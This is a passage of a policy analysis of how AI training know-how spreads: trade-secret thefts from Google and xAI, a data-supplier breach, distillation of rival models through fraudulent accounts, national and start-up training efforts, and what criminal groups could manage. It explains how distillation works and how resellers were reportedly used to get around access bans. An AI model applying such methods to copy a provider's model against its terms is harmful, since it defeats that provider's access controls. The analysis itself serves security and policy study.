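Stolen training code and documents about the cluster save a thief engineering time, but only on similar hardware. Meta's method for restarting part of a 100,000-GPU cluster is no use to a group with 400 GPUs. The thief also needs engineers who can replace the internal software that the victim's code depends on. Much of this material becomes outdated as new chips come out every year or two.

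Stolen research notes and data recipes can save experiments. In the year that Denain and Wu examined, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute for purposes other than the final training runs of released models. A thief with the complete records could skip some of that work and would have the exact set-up of each test, which a former employee would not. The thief would still need experienced researchers to judge which results hold for a different model, and enough chips to train that model. Exact settings go out of date within a year or two, but a list of bad data sources should stay useful for longer.

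### The documents Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft involved information about a computing cluster, not a model. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government.

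The two sides disagreed about how much the documents would help anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports the closing arguments. Prosecutors said their expert witnesses had testified that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of a system that took Google more than ten years to build. The defence replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, and that patents already disclosed some of the contents. A defence expert quoted by The Wire China found it "very implausible" that someone could replicate even parts of the system from the documents. The verdict doesn't settle this dispute, because the jury had to decide whether the documents were trade secrets, not whether anyone could build a cluster from them.

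Nobody seems to have tried to build one from the documents either. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them. He did use his experience at Google to look for work and money in China, with mixed results. According to The Wire China, a recruiter told him that one company's technical staff worried that engineers from Google might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google had built so much of its own infrastructure. An investment firm turned down a project he was pitching because the plan left out too many technical details.

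Ding then founded a company, Zhisuan, with two full-time employees and one part-time. He told investors he could build a platform of tens of thousands of chips. A start-up programme called MiraclePlus, which normally invests $300,000, took a stake. At $2 per GPU-hour, that sum would rent 10,000 GPUs for 15 hours. Google learned of the company from an outside tip, and the FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024, about three months after he set up the company. With more time he might have found a partner that already had a cluster, since he was courting several state-owned companies.

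The link to the Chinese government was the weakest part of the prosecution's case. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding knew or intended that a government would benefit from the theft, and they pointed to his application to a talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with two state-controlled organisations. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier that they did not have to show that a government had sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported.

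In August 2026 Judge Chhabria overturned Ding's convictions for economic espionage. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He thought the evidence suggested only that by late 2023, when Ding had already copied the documents, Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government".

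The theft convictions stand. Chhabria had earlier found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling. The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked entities in October. China's commerce ministry objected and said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

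### xAI's claims against a former engineer

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it lost much more than documents about its cluster. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had helped to train its Grok models. It alleged that he had taken trade secrets after accepting a job at OpenAI, and that he had admitted this in writing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). It accused him of taking its "entire code base", and claimed that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work.

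In September Judge Rita Lin barred Li from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files in his possession had been deleted (Reuters, *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI*, 2025). A court can make a temporary order like this one before deciding whether the allegations are true.

xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not identified any misconduct by OpenAI, only eight employees who had left for it at about the same time. The second version focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*, xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in RL and post-training and wanted to learn how xAI had trained Grok 4. Lin dismissed this version in June, for good. She found that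 xAI had not shown that OpenAI had encouraged Li to reveal secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. If asking candidates about their past work were enough, she wrote, any employer could be liable. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never obtained xAI's secrets. Neither ruling decided whether Li copied the files.

If xAI's account is right, its code would be easier to reuse than Google's documents, because xAI trains on Nvidia GPUs, as most other developers do. But xAI's second complaint was about what an engineer could explain in a talk. An experienced RL team might learn as much from an hour-long talk as from a large body of code, and theft would be much harder to prove in court.

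### A break-in at a data supplier

Suppliers of training data hold some of the know-how of several developers. In March 2026 one supplier, Mercor, confirmed a security incident, which it traced to a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to language models. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken Mercor's data, and Meta reportedly paused its work with the company.

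It is unclear how much of the data was about training customers' models. Tasks and marking schemes would be among the most reusable things a thief could take from a supplier, because they don't depend on a particular cluster or architecture. A developer that already ran RL could start using them within weeks, but an extortion group would benefit more from the ransom than from training on them.

### How distillation works

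A developer that wants to copy a rival's model by distillation first collects questions on the skills it wants. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. Next it removes the bad ones, for instance by running the code or comparing the results with known solutions. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers token by token:

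loss = −[ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂) + … + ln p(tₙ)] / n

The answer has n tokens, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the student gives the i-th token, given the question and the tokens before it. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. This is the same calculation as in pre-training, but on text the teacher wrote. Finally, the developer tests the student on new questions and collects more answers from the teacher where the student is weak.

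In the original form of distillation, the student model is trained on the probability that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the chosen token alone, because they also show which other tokens were likely. Customers of a closed model usually receive only the text, but someone with the weights can compute all the probabilities, which makes stolen weights more useful for distillation than a customer account.

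Choosing the questions and filtering the answers takes judgement, and a narrow set of examples can make the student model worse at other things. But a team that has post-trained a model before will already know most of this, and open software handles the training. The answers become outdated as the teacher model does, so a company that distilled last year's best model will want to repeat the job with this year's.

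### What the R1 students learned

DeepSeek released several small models that it had made by training versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI lists their percentage scores on AIME (a hard mathematics competition), MATH (generally easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The sizes are counts of active parameters, those used to process each token.

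| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Distillation transferred skill at the easier mathematics well even to the smallest student model, but not at the harder mathematics or the science. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. It also warns that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

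The training was very cheap. Epoch AI puts the data needed to distill R1 at around 4 billion tokens. One pass through that data with the 32-billion-parameter student takes 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 530 hours, which costs roughly $1,100 at $2 an hour. The student could learn to reason at that price only because Alibaba had already spent millions of dollars pre-training it, as Qwen2.5, on up to 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as many as the distillation needed.

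Epoch AI estimates that distillation gives a "several-fold" saving in compute, but calls the evidence weak. On GPQA, the models distilled from R1 did as well as models with several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH the saving was more than a hundredfold, so results on one skill are a poor guide to results on others. Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training tokens, but treats it as an upper limit because distillation was only part of Ai2's recipe. Its last example is GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's smaller version of GPT-5. People who compared the two models' answers preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time, though small models do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

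A saving of this size might by itself give a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute the factor of about four it needs to stay only four months behind. Better engineering alone might also provide that factor.

### Why a developer still has to learn RL

Distillation can improve a small model more than RL does. In DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47% on AIME after a large RL run without a teacher, and 72.6% after distillation. A developer that wants only a good small model can therefore get far by imitating a stronger one.

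Imitation works less well on long tasks, because the student learns from the teacher's attempts, which seldom contain the mistakes the student will make. If the student gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, it will finish without an error in only 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the teacher's examples may not show it how to recover in the rest. In RL the student learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes. It can also find methods the teacher never used, which a developer needs if it wants to overtake the teacher.

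The teacher can also help with RL by inventing tasks or grading the student's attempts. But the developer still has to build the environments and get the RL run to work, and it can't learn how to do that from a rival's answers.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and says the developers used resellers to get around this.

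| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says they were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for RL, safe answers to questions that China censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming agents and tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other firms. It says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. It competes with all three companies and defends export controls in the same post. The Chinese commerce ministry's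 denial in October 2026 was about trade secrets and did not address these accounts.

If the figures are right, the three companies gained very different amounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, more than twice what Ai2 used in all of Olmo 3's post-training. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model. The tokens would have cost $1.5 million at $15 per million, Anthropic's list price at the time for output from its mid-sized model. That is about 1% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

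DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. So few answers could hardly explain how good its models are, though DeepSeek may also have trained on other models' outputs or used accounts that Anthropic missed. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models, but its post does not measure how much any model improved.

It isn't clear that distillation is legally theft. Anthropic accuses the companies of breaking its terms of service, not of hacking its computers. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, gives arguments on both sides. A customer who pays for a product and studies how it behaves seems to be doing ordinary reverse engineering, which trade-secret law allows. On the other hand, the owner of a closed model sells only its answers, and distillation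 is meant to copy the abilities behind them.

A company can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning, or offering its best model only to selected customers, but it still has to show customers the answers they pay for.

### Who can steal, and who can use what they steal

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop.

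| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
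| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues designed the levels for model weights, but the levels also help to compare the other thefts. Ding acted alone, and so did Li if xAI's account is right, which puts both cases at level 3. The break-in at Mercor did not require a state's resources either. Distillation is not on the scale because the model's owner gives the customer access, though running thousands of false accounts takes some organisation.

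Weights should be the hardest to steal. A company can keep them on a limited number of machines and restrict how much data leaves those machines, so copying a terabyte would stand out. If the company reaches level 3, a thief would probably need a state's resources. Documents and code are small, and hundreds or thousands of engineers have to read them to do their jobs. Google's systems recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, according to testimony reported by The Wire China, and Google didn't notice most of what Ding copied until after the outside tip.

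Material that is easier to steal is harder to use. Running stolen weights takes a few engineers and one or two servers. A single insider could steal cluster documents and research records, but only an organisation with thousands of chips and an experienced team can do much with them. Criminals could therefore steal most of the know-how without being able to train a frontier model with it.

A state or a large company could avoid the cost of its own operation by buying stolen training records from a criminal group or recruiting an insider. The records may help less than the buyer expects, since the Soviet bomb programme still needed four years of work after it received Fuchs's description. An AI developer with a working cluster should gain faster than that, because it can run stolen code at once. A government without such a developer would have to build one first.

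The public record can't show how often states succeed. It contains only thefts that someone discovered, and a good intelligence service would try to leave no trace. No court has found that a government obtained training know-how from a leading AI company, but that is weak evidence that none has.

States have the smallest advantage over small groups in distillation. A few engineers can take a free pre-trained model and, with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, teach it one skill that a stronger model already has. If the stronger model is also open-weight, they don't need an account that a provider could close. They can't, however, repeat what MiniMax allegedly did and then train a frontier model on the result.

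## How far smaller states and small firms have got

Several smaller countries and small firms have trained their own large models since 2023. Most have published their results, so we can compare each model with the people and chips its developer had.

### Falcon and the Emirati university

The United Arab Emirates started early and had plenty of money. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 GPUs rented from Amazon. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, four and a half times as many as Meta had used for the largest Llama 2 model, released two months earlier. Falcon scored 68.7 on the main public leaderboard, compared with 67.4 for Llama 2. Both were roughly level with GPT-3.5, which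 OpenAI had released ten months before Falcon, and well behind GPT-4.

Falcon did so little better than Llama 2 evidently because Meta got more out of each operation, presumably through its data and experience. A shortage of chips can't explain the result. The institute had hired some of its know-how abroad. Several of Falcon's builders came from LightOn, a small French company, and soon moved on. Some founded another company in Paris, and the lead author of the paper on Falcon's web data joined Hugging Face. The institute's later models, through 2025, had at most 34 billion parameters.

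The country's other centre for such work is Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), whose president came from Carnegie Mellon University. In 2025 it opened laboratories in Paris and Silicon Valley, so it can employ people who don't want to move to Abu Dhabi. The university leads the project behind *LLM360 K2*, the run on 480 GPUs that had hardware trouble almost every week. The K2-Horizon models appear to come from the same programme. If so, the programme went from 65 billion parameters to 375 billion in about two years. But K2 Think, which attracted the most attention in 2025, was made by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

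Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put Emirati investment in AI, at home and abroad, at about $148 billion since early 2024. They point out that the chips and much of the hardware expertise are still American.

### Apertus and Sarvam

Switzerland spent far less and published nearly everything. In September 2025 the federal technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained the larger one on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips in a public supercomputer. The work took about 6 million GPU-hours, or $12 million at $2 an hour, and roughly a hundred researchers, engineers and students contributed. Apertus did about as well on general language tests as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was 14 months older, but was much weaker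 than the leading models in mathematics and programming.

Training the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out three months later and almost matched Grok 4, is only 4.2 × 10²⁴. The Swiss team had enough compute in its final run to train a far better model. Some of the gap in quality came from deliberate choices, because about 40% of the training text was in languages other than English and the team left out websites that had opted out of AI training. But Apertus was a dense model, in which every weight processes every token, while the best open-weight developers had switched to mixture-of-experts designs. The team had also not yet done large-scale RL on checkable tasks, although DeepSeek had published a method eight months earlier. Inexperience probably explains these last two differences better than a shortage of chips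 does.

In April 2025 the Indian government chose a private company, Sarvam, to build a national model and allotted it 4,096 H100 GPUs for six months. Sarvam's founders came from Indian research and public digital projects, not from a frontier laboratory. The company's first release after that, a further-trained version of a model from the French company Mistral, drew criticism in India. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models of its own. The larger has 105 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active for each token, and Sarvam trained it on about 12 trillion tokens. Sarvam compares it with open-weight models of similar size that OpenAI and Alibaba had released about six months earlier, so it was further behind the best closed models.

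That run took about 7 × 10²³ operations. At 40% of their rated speed, 4,096 H100s would finish it in about five days, and at a fifth of that pace in less than a month. The allotment was evidently large enough for a bigger final run, though the GPUs arrived in stages and experiments used some of the time. Woodward and Rogoyski describe India's programme as aiming for models that are useful in Indian languages, for example in health and education, so matching the frontier may not have been the goal.

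### South Korea's contest

South Korea set up its programme as a contest between state-supported teams, with a deadline every six months. According to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), the government picked five teams in August 2025 and planned to spend about $350 million in total. For the first round, it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s for the three teams that lacked their own, and bought about $45 million of data, mostly from Korean publishers and broadcasters.

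It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad. Only one, the start-up Upstage, accepted. It planned to bring in scholars from Stanford and New York University, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). One experienced engineer from a leading Chinese developer now earns about $1.4 million a year, so the money could not have paid for a team. The other four relied on their existing staff. Three of them, LG, SK Telecom and Naver, had been training language models since before ChatGPT.

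In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped two teams from its sovereign AI project, during a dispute over what counts as training a model from scratch. The science ministry wanted a domestic model, which it defined as one whose developer had done everything from design to pre-training (Digital Today). A foreign model with further training did not qualify. Naver's entry had its own language model, but its vision encoder, a separate network that turns images into numbers the language model can read, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Venture Square reports that the entry met the standard for performance but not for originality. The ministry said Naver had fine-tuned existing overseas models (The Korea Herald, *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*). Naver had argued the week before that the encoder was a kind of tool it could replace with its own (The Asia Business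 Daily, *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*).

Kan and colleagues say the government settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. The rule allowed foreign architectures, but each team had to train every part of its model itself, including encoders, starting from random weights. This is a reasonable test of whether a team can carry out a training run, because the team has to get every stage to work. It is also hard to prove that weights were copied. The same month, a Korean executive accused Upstage of deriving its model Solar Open from one of Z.ai's, because some of the weights looked alike. Upstage showed its checkpoints and training logs, and he apologised.

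But a model can pass this test and still depend heavily on foreign know-how. About 70% of the training text for Motif 3, a later entry, came from Nvidia's public Nemotron collection, and its design combines methods that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had published.

### Motif's small team

Motif Technologies replaced one of the teams that dropped out. Kan and colleagues describe it as a start-up with fewer than 30 people and $17 million in funding, which split off from Moreh, a Korean AI infrastructure company, in February 2025. Its first report, *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists 25 names, which is consistent with that headcount. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, had led the training of a larger model at Moreh on AMD chips, according to Digital Today. That job gave him experience training models on unusual hardware with Moreh's own software, though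 not at a frontier laboratory.

Motif Technologies (2025) trained its first model, with 2.6 billion parameters, on 2.4 trillion tokens in 42 days, using 384 AMD GPUs. For the contest, the state gave it 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs and money for data, according to Digital Today. In July 2026 it released Motif 3, which has 314 billion parameters, 13.2 billion of them active. Training Motif 3 on 12.5 trillion tokens took about 10²⁴ operations, roughly 26 times as many as the first model. If each GPU sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the cluster would have needed about 37 days. Kan and colleagues put the cost of all the compute, including experiments, at about $15 million.

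*Motif 3* shows how the team used borrowed methods and where it had to find its own. Before the main run, the team compared new designs in models of about 10 billion parameters. During the run, the routers in some early layers occasionally began sending too many tokens to a few experts and too few to the rest. The team replaced the faulty router with a copy of a working one from a neighbouring layer, and says the problem did not return. For post-training, it first made seven specialist versions of the model, six of them with RL, and then trained a single model to combine their skills.

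Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world with a score of 47 on an index of many tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). A closed model had already scored 51 in about March on what appears to be the same index, which would put Motif 3 at least four months behind the frontier.

Motif also did better than larger Korean companies with more staff. It scored ten points more than Upstage, and Kan and colleagues say both start-ups clearly outperformed SK Telecom and LG, whose models were more than twice as large. SK Telecom and LG used Nvidia's standard training software, while Motif wrote its own. Lim argues that a developer with less compute can't win if it uses the same architecture, data and methods as everyone else.

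The government nevertheless eliminated Motif in August. Motif came first on the benchmarks, which counted for 40% of the marks, but last with the expert reviewers and with the users who tried the models. The users knew whose model they were testing, and the experts marked factors such as future plans and effects on Korean industry, so neither result is good evidence that the model was weak. Motif may also have prepared its model too closely for the benchmarks.

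Motif's success shows that fewer than 30 people can have enough know-how to train a model within several months of the frontier if someone else provides the chips. Because the state supplied Motif's GPUs, this does not show that a small group could do the same without state backing.

### Out of reach, or worth pooling

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that training frontier models is out of reach for states with little existing capability. Such a state would have to spend billions of dollars, and more each year, and find as much electricity as a large power station produces. It would also need a research workforce that it doesn't have and that, they argue, "cannot be hired at national scale". They think "money alone does not buy" the leading companies' know-how. They advise these states to run open-weight models on their own computers and adapt them to local languages, which would cost tens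 to hundreds of millions.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, argues that middle-sized countries could reach the frontier by pooling their chips, data and researchers. It projects that the leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, amounts that few countries could keep paying alone, but it warns that these projections are unreliable.

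Abecassis and colleagues agree with Woodward and Rogoyski that a single middle-sized country would probably fail, and Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a determined state can always build last year's model. The two papers differ mainly on whether a coalition could recruit the experts it would need.

Abecassis and colleagues say that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. They suggest that good salaries, large clusters and a public mission could "call home" many of them. But the count includes anyone born elsewhere, so a Canadian who has spent fifteen years at Google in California would count. Citations are also weak evidence of who can keep a run going on thousands of GPUs. China, whose companies pay well and already have large clusters, has won back only a small share of its researchers in America. Pooling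 would help in one way, since researchers are more likely to move if their colleagues and a large cluster move with them.

A coalition would have enough chips to train a model a few months behind the frontier. According to the Oxford proposal, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and about 1.1 million in the United States. If all 79,000 worked together at 40% of their rated speed, they could complete the computation for DeepSeek-V3.2's final training run in less than two days. In practice, the chips are spread across many places and have other users, and a developer's experiments need several times as much compute as the final run. Still, the obstacle would be organising an experienced team and giving it the chips, rather than the total number of chips.

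### Firms founded by people from large laboratories

Small firms whose founders left a large laboratory got their know-how by bringing in people who already had it. Yi Tay had spent his career at Google before he co-founded Reka. *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* describes what he could not take with him (Tay, 2024).

Reka rented clusters of hundreds to thousands of GPUs from several providers and could not tell beforehand which would work. Some failed every few hours. Others had such slow storage that saving a checkpoint could time out, and one provider accidentally deleted a checkpoint. At Google, Tay's team had once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and it never failed. Google's staff could also reach their data and start jobs from anywhere, whereas Reka had to set up each new cluster separately. Reka also wrote its own tools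 for monitoring and saving checkpoints, and installed its own file system.

Reka could not afford Google's method of testing each choice at several sizes either. It ran a few short ablations and changed many things at once, relying on instinct. Tay thinks this worked because the founders had trained enough models elsewhere to know which changes to try. In less than a year, Reka built a 21-billion-parameter model that he says matched GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro. By then, GPT-3.5 was more than a year old and GPT-4 had been out for about eleven months.

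Mistral's founders left Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023 to start the company in Paris, and two of them had worked on Meta's first Llama model. By that December, Mistral had released a model about as good as GPT-3.5. It is no longer a small firm. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and trained Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, on about 3,000 H200 GPUs. When that model came out in December 2025, more than ten months after DeepSeek's R1, it had no reasoning version. Mistral Large 4 followed in October 2026.

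Both firms very quickly got to within about a year of the frontier, so know-how from a large laboratory was valuable in 2023. Such know-how seems to matter less now. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer founded, raised $2 billion in its first round, more than a hundred times what Motif had. Its larger open-weight model, Inkling, scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 (The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*), six points below Motif 3. Kan and colleagues make the fair point that open-weight models are not the company's main business.

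### Firms without such founders

Arcee AI, an American start-up of about 30 people, had mostly adapted other developers' models until 2025, and its founders did not come from a frontier laboratory. It trained Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion parameters, in 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs. The project cost about $20 million, half the venture capital the company had raised, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. According to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*, the company bet much of its remaining cash on the project.

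Arcee bought some of the know-how it lacked. Prime Intellect supplied the cluster and helped to run it, and another start-up, DatologyAI, prepared the training data. Arcee's engineers still had to deal with early runs in which the router used the experts more and more unevenly. They traced this to a fixed-size correction, which overshot when an expert was slightly overloaded and did too little when it was badly overloaded. They replaced it with one that scaled with the imbalance. Because they were short of time, they introduced it with five other changes, so they can't say how much each helped.

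A version of Trinity with reasoning training came out in April 2026. It scored 91.9 on one test of agents, compared with 93.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Trinity scored 76.3 and Claude scored 89.2. Trinity was therefore close to the frontier on the agent test but about a year behind on GPQA, where DeepSeek's R1 had scored 71.5 in January 2025.

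Prime Intellect, whose founders did not come from the largest laboratories, moved from pre-training its own model to post-training another firm's. In 2024 it pre-trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s spread over several countries. This showed that a small firm could train across distant sites, but the model was far below the frontier. For INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, it post-trained a free 106-billion-parameter model from Z.ai, using 512 H200s for about two months. That is about 740,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 an hour. The result was good at competition mathematics and programming for its size. A firm of this kind can learn to do reinforcement learning well while leaving pre-training, the more expensive stage, to others.

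The American start-up Magic makes a much stronger claim in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It says it matched DeepSeek-V4's largest pre-trained model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for about $0.5 million. If that is right, know-how can replace most of the chips in pre-training. But Magic measured the result itself, in bits per byte on text it had chosen, and no outsider has confirmed it. The model would also look unusually efficient if its training data resembled the test text.

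The firms described here all finished training their models. A firm that runs out of money halfway seldom publishes a report, so nobody knows how many attempts failed.

### Telling missing know-how from missing compute

Most of these developers were short of both compute and experience, so their distance from the frontier does not show which shortage mattered more. The two effects are easier to separate where a developer had as much compute as others who did better. The operation counts below come from the usual rule.

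| Model | Release | Chips | Final run (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | Up to 4,096 A100s | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Up to 4,096 GH200s | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | 2,048 B300s | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Sarvam 105B | February 2026 | Up to 4,096 H100s | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Motif 3 | July 2026 | 768 B200s | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

Falcon and Apertus are the best evidence of missing know-how, because each was trained with more compute than a model of about the same date that was as good or much better. The evidence from Apertus is less certain, because its developers accepted some of the shortfall in performance to support more languages and respect copyright.

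Ten months after Apertus, Motif 3 was a far more capable model trained with about a sixth of the compute. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found, shared progress would explain about a threefold gain in compute efficiency over that time. The rest must come from Motif's own choices, its data and its post-training. Motif's lead over SK Telecom and LG also suggests that these mattered, because neither company was short of chips by comparison.

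The cases of Reka, Arcee and Mistral don't show which of the two explanations is right. Tay blames a lack of compute for Reka's shortage of ablations, but bad clusters also wasted some of the compute Reka paid for, and a larger company would have had the staff to fix them. Sarvam's case is also hard to judge, because outsiders don't know how much of its compute allotment arrived in time or was used for experiments.

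### When the frontier moves

In 2023, a team could train a good model if it knew how to pre-train a dense model on a few thousand GPUs. To stay close to the frontier, it then had to learn to balance mixture-of-experts models and, after September 2024, to do RL on long chains of reasoning. Hired know-how therefore goes out of date, and the people who could update it are free to leave. Tay, for example, has returned to Google DeepMind. Reka raised another $110 million in 2025, but the open-weight models it released that year had 21 billion parameters, no more than its model of early 2024.

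The developers that kept up trained models repeatedly. Mistral could do so because it raised far more money. LG moved to a larger model, though its scores rose only modestly. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, justified the move by saying that small models could not close the gap with the leading companies and that LG would use the know-how from this stage to reach its final target (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). LG had just won another round of state support, so he had reason to present slow progress as an investment.

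A state has an advantage because it can keep paying for training runs when investors would stop, but it can also cut funding to a capable team by mistake. Motif no longer has government support, and Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave Korea to find money and chips. If it left, its published report and code would still be available, but Korea would lose the people who had shown they could use them.

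## What criminal and militant groups can and cannot do

Motif and Arcee could advertise for engineers, rent clusters in their own names and publish accounts of what went wrong. A criminal or militant group can do none of this safely, and few are likely to have anyone who has trained a large model. But a group that wants to do harm with AI can use or adapt an existing model, which takes far fewer people and chips and much less skill than training one from scratch.

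### Five tasks of rising difficulty

The table sets out what each task needs. The numbers of people are rough estimates from the size of known projects.

| Task | People | Chips | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model | One or two | One GPU for a small model, one or two servers for a very large one | Ordinary system administration |
| Fine-tune it | One to three | One to eight GPUs for hours or days | Choosing examples, testing the result |
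| Apply large-scale RL to it | Five to twenty | Hundreds of GPUs for weeks | Building tasks and graders, finding faults that give no error message |
| Pre-train a mid-sized model | Ten to thirty | Hundreds of GPUs, or about a thousand, for a month or two | Preparing data, choosing a recipe, keeping the run going |
| Train a frontier model | Hundreds | Tens of thousands of GPUs, plus more for experiments | All of this at full scale, much of it unpublished |

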